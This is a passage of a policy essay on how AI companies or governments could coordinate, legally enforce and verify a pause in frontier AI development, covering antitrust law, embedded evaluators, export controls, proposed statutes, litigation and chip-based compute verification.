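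Felstead's most important point is that the features that make a pause trustworthy also make it easier to attack in court. Firm commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties for cheating are all evidence that an agreement exists. A vague understanding would be legally safer but would give each company little reason to believe that the others would keep to it.

European law raises much the same problem. Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would say their case is different because they would be holding back a dangerous technology, rather than one that protected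 the public. Article 101 exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, so the companies could argue that safer AI is progress. They would also have to show that the slowdown was indispensable to achieving it.

### Legal ways to coordinate

Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate about antitrust exemptions suggests. They could, for example, agree on common tests or share incident reports. They are still likely to be cautious. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial collaboration.

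A safety standard can also slow companies down indirectly. For example, requiring every developer to test a model for 60 days before using it delays them all by 60 days. But a standard looks more like a limit on output the more it resembles a timetable. One antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

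Companies that want more certainty can ask the US government about a planned agreement before they make it. The Justice Department issues business review letters, which state whether it intends to challenge the agreement, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues advisory opinions. Most of the experts consulted by the Chamber, a business lobby, opposed an exemption for the AI industry, and the most common view was that this kind of guidance would help. One expert also objected to letting officials weigh competition against safety, arguing that the agencies lack the expertise and might go on to weigh competition against many other social and economic goals. In 2026, the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. However, guidance would not stop subscribers or state governments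 from suing, and subscribers brought the September lawsuit.

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, offers stronger protection. Section 708 lets competitors make a "voluntary agreement" with the president's approval if conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Companies that follow such an agreement can use it as a legal defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. Using it to restrain an industry would be unusual and would require the president's support.

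Congress could also pass an exemption. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". That would cover talks but might not cover an agreement to slow down. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

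The request drew opposition from both the right and the left. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), an article in the liberal Washington Monthly, called it "a ruse". The clearest statement from a competition authority came on 15 September, when FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing companies work together.

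Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but it is a better argument against a broad exemption than a narrow one. Congress could limit an exemption to a named safety measure, require officials to attend the meetings and set an expiry date. An exemption would still not bind the European Commission, which does not seem to have said publicly how it would treat an AI slowdown.

A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at the same point would avoid most of these difficulties, because the companies would be obeying it rather than conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

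### Promises that depend on other promises

Even if the legal problem were solved, each company would still be afraid of stopping while its rivals carried on. A conditional pledge addresses this by taking effect only once enough others have signed. Anthropic made an informal version in June, when it offered to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

In the two-firm game, each company gets 1 if both race and 3 if both pause. A pledge that takes effect only if both sign makes joining safer. A company that refuses to sign gets 1, while a company that signs gets 3 if its rival also signs and 1 if it doesn't. Signing can't leave it worse off, so it can sign without trusting its rival. It still has to worry about cheating afterwards, because a company that secretly breaks the pledge gets 4, and the pledge does nothing to detect this.

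With more companies, it becomes difficult to decide how many must sign before the agreement takes effect. If four out of five are enough, each company may hope to be the fifth, free to race while the others wait. If all five have to sign, any one of them can block the plan or demand concessions for joining. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a similar problem. It could take effect only once enough of the big industrial emitters had ratified it, so after the United States refused, it depended on Russia, which held out until late 2004.

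The pledge also has to account for companies that never sign. Moonshot's best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American models in early December. If the American companies paused for much longer than that, Moonshot could catch up with those public models. Their pledge could include a release clause that lets them resume if an outsider gets too close. The clause would make the pledge easier to sign, but might also make the pause short.

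If the companies exchanged such pledges publicly, the subscribers' lawyers would have much better evidence than they have now. The companies might do better to send their pledges to the government and ask it to turn them into an order or an agreement under the Defense Production Act.

### A pause triggered by a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a different trigger in 2023, in a scheme called coordinated pausing. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops further work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate the danger, find ways to reduce it, and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Because a failed test triggers the pause, nobody has to choose a date in advance or persuade rivals that a pause is needed.

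The proposed versions of the scheme differ mainly in who makes the companies stop. Felstead finds that stronger versions generally carry more legal risk, except when the law requires companies to stop.

| Version | Who makes a company pause | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | The company itself, under public pressure | Low, as there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The other companies, through a joint contract | High: a court may see a limit on output |
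| Shared auditor | An auditor that has a separate contract with each company | Lower, but one company's failure still holds back the rest |
| Legal requirement | The government | Very little |

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment test results, its rivals carried on. If the companies had had a coordinated pausing agreement that covered alignment as well as dangerous capabilities, OpenAI would have told Anthropic and Google what had gone wrong. They would then have stopped work on any similar model, and OpenAI would have lost less by being careful.

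But Anthropic and Google would have suffered for a failure in another company's model, so they would have had a strong reason to argue that their own models were not similar. A company that expects a failed test to stop the whole industry may also test less thoroughly or choose easier tests. Having one auditor run the same tests at every company removes much of that temptation, which is a good reason to prefer the shared-auditor version if regulators would allow it.

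### Checking a joint promise from inside

Evaluators embedded at each company could do the auditor's work. If the companies promised not to start pretraining a new model before January, for example, each evaluator would compare the company's total computing capacity with its records of what the chips were doing, ask about any large block of unexplained use, and interview the people who schedule training runs. The evaluator would then tell the other companies whether the company had kept its promise, without revealing how its models worked.

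METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a useful trial of this kind of work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. This data includes much of what an evaluator would need to check a slowdown.

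METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. If the companies had promised to go no faster than 1.5 times their old pace, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic had kept its promise. Evaluators could check a promise about a particular event, such as the start of a training run, much more easily than one about the pace of progress.

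The other difficulty was secrecy. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to say that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. This arrangement is sensible for informing the public, but in a joint slowdown the other AI developers would most need convincing, and they would have to trust the evaluator without seeing that evidence.

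### Who controls the evaluators' reports

In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team would have employee-like access and publish the results of its risk assessments. It also said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto a report.

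OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal in a short slowdown. If the companies agreed to slow down for six weeks and a report of cheating came out in the eighth week, the company that cheated would already have gained what it wanted.

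METR now works inside both companies, so it could apply the same standard to each. It could also pass secrets between them. Competition lawyers would want rules about what its staff could share, because rivals can collude through an intermediary.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his new official name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives who signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

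- **Internal controls** that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking other systems.
- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** that independently assesses the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

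The accord committed Google, Meta and xAI to outside evaluation, which goes beyond what Musk and Hassabis had reportedly offered two weeks earlier. It does not require the employee-like access in Amodei's plan. It also does not limit the pace of development, so a company could have all four layers in place and still train the largest model it could afford as quickly as possible.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, although its signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

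The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which gives them an obvious place to discuss a slowdown. But the president's approval would not make an agreement to slow down legal. In a 1940 case against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that tacit approval from federal officials gave the companies no immunity.

### Should the industry police itself?

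Karpf thinks evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill will not restrain it. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's investors do, he argues, the evaluators will share the company's interests. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, many will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He expects something like the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the fraud that destroyed both companies.

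Part of this objection can be answered. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, and it told readers how much evidence Anthropic had removed. Amodei has also moved towards Karpf's position. His November essay lists embedded evaluators among the measures he wants Congress to require. And since the president had told the companies to police themselves, the realistic alternative to voluntary evaluators that autumn was probably to have none.

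None of this gives METR power over Anthropic. The company can still end the arrangement, and it would be most tempted to do so when the evaluators were about to report something damaging. Companies in a joint slowdown could agree to treat sending the evaluators away as a breach. If one of them did it, the others would find out almost at once and could resume work themselves. This would keep the honest companies from falling far behind, but it would end the slowdown, and the company that broke the agreement would pay no fine.

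## What could a government order, and how would it enforce the order?

A government can fine a developer, refuse it a permit or send inspectors into its data centres only if the law allows it. In 2023 Brookings argued that no federal or state body in the United States had clear legal authority to halt the training of large AI systems, and that the government lacked the staff and technology to check that developers had stopped. A moratorium would therefore have to rely on companies and universities to certify that they were not doing forbidden work, and officials would have no easy way even to list who had to certify.

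Brookings is still right about legal authority over training, but its worry about the list is out of date for the largest runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which California's AI safety law applies, takes about 32,000 H100 chips working for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak. Chipmakers and cloud companies know which customers have that many. Officials would not have to rely on a developer's word, because outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and a law could require every large developer to admit them. But the worry about the list still holds for runs a thousand times smaller, which thousands of companies and universities could carry out.

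Brookings did not consider export controls, which the US government used in June 2026 to take two models off the market within hours.

### The June 2026 export controls

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for the government to review the most capable models before release. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing but created a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities, which a licensing system would need. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was calling for the government to go further and require tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

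Two days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable had been on general sale for three days. Mythos was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only selected organisations could use it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and said other public models could find them too.

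Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawfare called the practical effect "a global kill switch". Anthropic's older models stayed available.

*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes how the government backed down in stages, first letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, then ending the controls on 30 June. Fable was back on sale by 1 July. Anthropic announced that it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

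OpenAI received a request rather than an order, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" for users who had expected a full launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center, a liberal think tank, reasonably suspects that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic.

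### Why export controls stop a release but not a training run

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two grounds for the order to Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for a particular item because a foreign military or intelligence service might use it. The department can send such a letter without publishing a rule or asking for comments, which is why it could act quickly.

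Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which is how the order could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff. It is much less clear that an AI company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question, since the model never leaves the company's computers. Harvard Law Review calls this unsettled. Anthropic complied, and the government lifted the order after 18 days, so the episode did not settle the question. A company would have difficulty fighting such an order, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual court review.

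None of this gives the government power over training itself, because a team of American citizens training a model in Tennessee isn't exporting anything. The government could forbid a company's foreign researchers to work on the model, which would slow any laboratory that employs many of them, but their American colleagues could carry on. This limit was evident that September, when OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, only about two months after the government had cleared GPT-5.6.

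Export controls are also weak against open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can work only at certain points in the supply chain.

Critics on the left and right think the government now has a licensing system without a licensing law. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and objects that officials justified the controls on Anthropic with verbal evidence and no report from expert evaluators. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could show favouritism by holding back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. The administration reportedly finished its review framework in August but kept it secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit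 by the group Protect Democracy to obtain it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers. This system fails the most basic test of a practical moratorium because developers can't read the rules they are supposed to follow.

### Laws in Europe, California and New York

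The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest public powers over frontier models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers.

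But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission might learn of a training run in advance, because a developer has to notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold. The Commission could then warn the developer against expecting to sell the model in Europe. That might make the run less profitable, but a developer that wanted the model mainly for its own research could still go ahead.

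California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP must report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a weaker version much closer to California's law.

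| Power | Strongest measure | Could it stop a training run? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US export controls | Ban on access by foreign nationals | No, though it could remove foreign researchers from the project |
| EU AI Act | Withdrawal from the European market; fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| California's SB 53 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No |
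| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |

### What a statute would need

A law to stop training would need a threshold, most likely in training compute. The European and Californian laws show that legislators can define one, which partly answers Brookings's question about how to define the forbidden work. The threshold has to count all the computation that goes into a model, including later fine-tuning, or developers will split one large run into several small ones. An agency also needs the power to lower the threshold as algorithms improve.

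Developers would need a licence for any run above the threshold. They would tell the agency where the chips were, how much computation they planned and how they would keep the model secure. The agency would have to answer by a deadline. Licensing would let the same law support different policies. The agency could refuse every licence during a moratorium, grant a limited number to slow development, or refuse only projects that failed a safety test. Politicians who disagree about a pause could therefore agree to create the agency.

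Cloud companies, which rent out chips, would have to report their large customers. Otherwise a developer could rent 8,000 H100s from each of four companies, and none of the four would know they were jointly supplying a run of 10^26 FLOP. The United States has tried part of this. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and his administration proposed making cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

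Inspectors would need a right to enter data centres and see records of how the chips had been used. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an owner refuses them entry, but that they do not need evidence of a crime to get one. An AI law could go further by making consent to inspections a condition of every licence. Legislators could also encourage employees to report breaches by offering rewards, as US financial regulators do. This would weaken Brookings' claim that breaches would go unnoticed unless a whistleblower happened to come forward.

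Existing fines are far too small to enforce a halt. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, so California's maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of its revenue. Europe's maximum would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. If inspectors caught half of all breaches, a company that cheated would lose on average about 1.5 per cent of a year's revenue to the European fine. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue grew 47 per cent in a single quarter. Taking away what a company gained by cheating would probably deter more. The US Federal Trade Commission has already made companies delete algorithms they had built with improperly obtained data. Under an AI law, a company could similarly be made to delete an illegal model, its licence to train others could be suspended, and executives who hid a training run could face prison.

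Finally, the law would need an end date or a condition for ending. Brookings predicted that as a six-month pause ran out, people would disagree over whether to extend, lift or replace it, and that companies could not plan hiring or investment in the meantime. This is still a good objection. A law could end the pause on a fixed date unless Congress votes to renew it, which would protect companies from a ban that continues through neglect, as the American ban on funding research into in vitro fertilisation did. But companies could simply wait and lobby against renewal. A fixed term would also help the government in court if AI companies sought compensation for idle chips. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation.

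### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a federal law on frontier AI. The law would give the government a power that every law in the table above lacks, though it would not be a moratorium. He says the government should be able to block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He also wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", presumably partly because of his company's experience in June.

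| What a moratorium law needs | Amodei's outline |
| --- | --- |
| A threshold set in advance | Rules for companies at or near the frontier, with further limits based on capability |
| A licence before each large run | A risk assessment when training starts; power to block a run that is too dangerous |
| Reports from developers and cloud companies | Incident reports from developers; a block on China's remote use of data centres |
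| Inspection | Mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders; embedded evaluators |
| Penalties | Existing liability for harm remains, even for companies that obey the new law |
| An end date or condition | Limits on a model until its safety and security catch up with its capabilities |

The biggest difference is that a moratorium would ban training any model above the threshold until the ban ended, while Amodei would generally allow training unless the government found a particular project too dangerous. Under his approach, officials would need good evidence about a model that did not exist yet. A government with the powers he proposes could still come close to a pause by setting the capability limits low. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

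Anthropic CEO Amodei's fourth principle, the speed limit on recursive self-improvement, would make every frontier developer observe a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait after training a significantly more capable model. Anthropic may also lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A waiting period is easier to state than a ban on using AI for AI research because it has a start date and a length, though lawyers would still argue over what counts as "significantly" more capable.

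Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is nearly worthless. He compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop rather than slow down a little. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would then add 12 weeks, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months. These figures are probably too high, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited. The longer wait would still add a useful amount of time, but governments would need more than 12 weeks to respond to almost anything.

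### Prospects in Congress

Amodei's outline is not yet a bill, but two bills introduced in the summer of 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, deal with some of the same problems. The Center for American Progress calls them "early attempts". Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will then control both houses, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be a top priority. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects Trump to veto any regulation and thinks Congress is unlikely to have the votes to override him. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen how their inaction hurt them in the midterm elections. Cohen's forecast seems more realistic for a law that could block training.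 Trump has shown some interest in further safeguards, but he has mostly told AI companies to police themselves, as he did with the White House accord in September.

### Halting new data centres

Some politicians would rather restrict data centre construction, which does not require defining a dangerous model. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting new AI data centres across the United States until Congress passes national safeguards. Their bill has not become law. Maine's legislature passed a temporary halt on large data centres in April, but the governor vetoed it.

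Governments would have less trouble finding the authority to halt data-centre construction, because state and local governments already decide who may build what. Inspectors can also see whether a building site is active. But a halt to construction does nothing about existing chips. The computing capacity added each quarter now doubles every nine months. If the world's total capacity grows at the same rate, a one-year halt everywhere would leave developers with about 40 per cent of the computing power they would otherwise have had. That would slow them considerably, but they could still train models as large as today's. A halt in one state would mostly move construction to another.

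### The lawsuit against five AI companies

A court could also order companies to stop, without waiting for Congress. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. In their complaint, the nonprofits cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings, and argue that no other industry is allowed to treat developing unsafe products "as inevitable".

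The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they allege that five practices are unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. When the suit became public, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

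The suit will probably not produce a general halt. The plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property, and to prove that a practice is "unlawful" they have to identify another law it breaks. No statute forbids training a large model. They can argue more broadly that the practice is unfair, but California judges sometimes decline such cases when a ruling would mean setting complex economic policy, which they prefer to leave to legislators. Any order would also bind only the five defendants. The case could still matter if it gets far enough that each side has to hand over documents, because the companies might have to reveal what they know about the dangers of their unreleased models.

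### Would a ban violate free speech?

Companies would certainly challenge a moratorium under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Brookings thought a company had a good, though untested, argument that the amendment gives it the right to train a model on data it obtained lawfully. The argument is that if reading and learning from a text are protected, then having a computer learn from it is protected too.

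The best reply is that a limit on training compute restricts an activity regardless of what the resulting model might say. Courts usually allow such a rule if it serves an important public interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. A cap on very large runs would leave companies free to train smaller models on the same texts, so it would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. A rule that allowed only models with approved political views would be much less likely to be upheld.

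Restricting the publication of weights is harder. US appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects computer code, but in 2001 one of them upheld an order forbidding a website to post a DVD-copying program, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court could treat weights the same way, since hardly anyone reads them and their purpose is to make a model run. But to keep weights from spreading, a government has to act before they are public, and courts are most suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that because nobody knows whether weights are speech, any licensing system should include free-speech protections from the start. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, requiring the censor to decide quickly and go to court to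 justify a ban. The secret framework of August 2026 gives the public no assurance that it includes either requirement.

A ban on publishing research would be the hardest to defend, because a scientific paper is plainly speech. But in 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, relying partly on a law that classifies nuclear weapons information even when a private citizen works it out. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material. Congress could pass a comparable law for the most dangerous AI methods, which would slow their spread to other developers. A company that discovered one could keep using it, though, unless the law also restricted the research.

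## Could inspectors detect a forbidden training run?

Inspectors with access to data centres could probably detect a training run as large as those behind today's frontier models. But the most detailed draft treaty sets its limit on training compute nearly a thousand times lower, and a large data centre could exceed that limit in a working day. Checking compliance at that level without exposing company and military secrets requires equipment that nobody has finished building.

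### The limits in the draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need the coalition's approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which inspectors would monitor. Smaller runs would need no approval, and people could keep using existing models.

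Some models that anyone can already download took more computation to train than the proposed limit allows. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also allowed for algorithmic progress before any agreement takes effect.

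The draft would also require owners to register their AI chips and move any large group of them into facilities that inspectors monitor. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect companies and universities but hardly any private individuals.

### From five years to seven hours

An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The table shows how long groups of different sizes would take to reach three possible limits.

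| H100 chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Sixteen H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so someone who obeyed the rule on chips would need about five years to break the ban on training. But the same 16 chips could pass 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for needing approval, in 18 days. Inspectors who visited only the large sites would therefore miss many of the runs that need approval, and the coalition would have to rely on the owners of small clusters to apply for it.

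If the parties lowered the training limit tenfold to keep up with better algorithms, they could preserve the five-year margin only by stopping anyone from keeping more than one or two chips outside a monitored facility.

A large data centre could finish a forbidden training run between inspections. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete about a hundred such runs in a month, so an inspector who visited monthly might find nothing wrong each time. Inspectors would have to stay on site or have trustworthy records of the chips' work.

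A higher limit of 10^26 FLOP, about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, would be much easier to enforce. A site with 100,000 chips would need a month to reach it in one run. Governments could also exempt clusters of up to 1,600 chips and keep the same five-year margin. But developers could legally use 25 times the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1.

Scher and colleagues also describe phasing in the agreement. This seems more realistic than starting at 10^24 FLOP, because inspectors could gain experience at the largest sites first. But developers would keep making progress in the meantime.

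### Counting chips and confirming their location

Inspectors have to locate AI chips before they can check how the chips are being used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments should concentrate on tracking chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to detect, and a developer may be able to combine several small ones for a single run. But nearly all the chips come from a few factories. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations (2025).

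Inspectors would record each finished AI chip at the factory, check that it reached its registered data centre, and use visits and security cameras to confirm that it stayed there. None of this needs new technology. The number of chips is also manageable. Americans buy more than twice as many new cars and trucks in a year as Nvidia sells AI chips, and state governments register all of those vehicles.

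Chips already in use are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest of the estimate is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

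China could declare these chips under an agreement, but the United States would struggle to tell whether China had declared all of them. Epoch AI's high and low estimates differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 16 data centres the size of Huawei's at Horinger.

A register would also need to record who uses each chip. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) thinks smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. An inspector could find all those servers at their registered addresses and still not know that a Chinese company was training a model on them.

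Inspectors can help confirm a chip's location by timing its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal must travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Servers in several places can narrow the area down. This would show that a chip registered in Texas is not in China, but not which building it is in.

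*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares ways to find smuggled chips. It recommends timed messages of this kind, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET thinks governments could afford such a system, which would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But it warns that the method has significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention. A government trying to hide chips would have far more skill and money than a smuggler, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before inspectors could rely on their responses.

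### Checking what declared chips are doing

Under the draft agreement, inspectors would first determine whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. This can be hard because training also involves running the model. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model attempts practice tasks many times, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the successful attempts. The chips spend much of their time producing answers, just as they do when serving customers. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would struggle to classify a chip's work from outward signs such as power consumption if the owner were a state trying to mislead them.

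A more promising approach is compute accounting, which embedded evaluators could also use to check a promise between companies. Inspectors verify as much of a data centre's records as they can and look at what is left over:

unexplained chip-hours = total chip-hours − verified chip-hours

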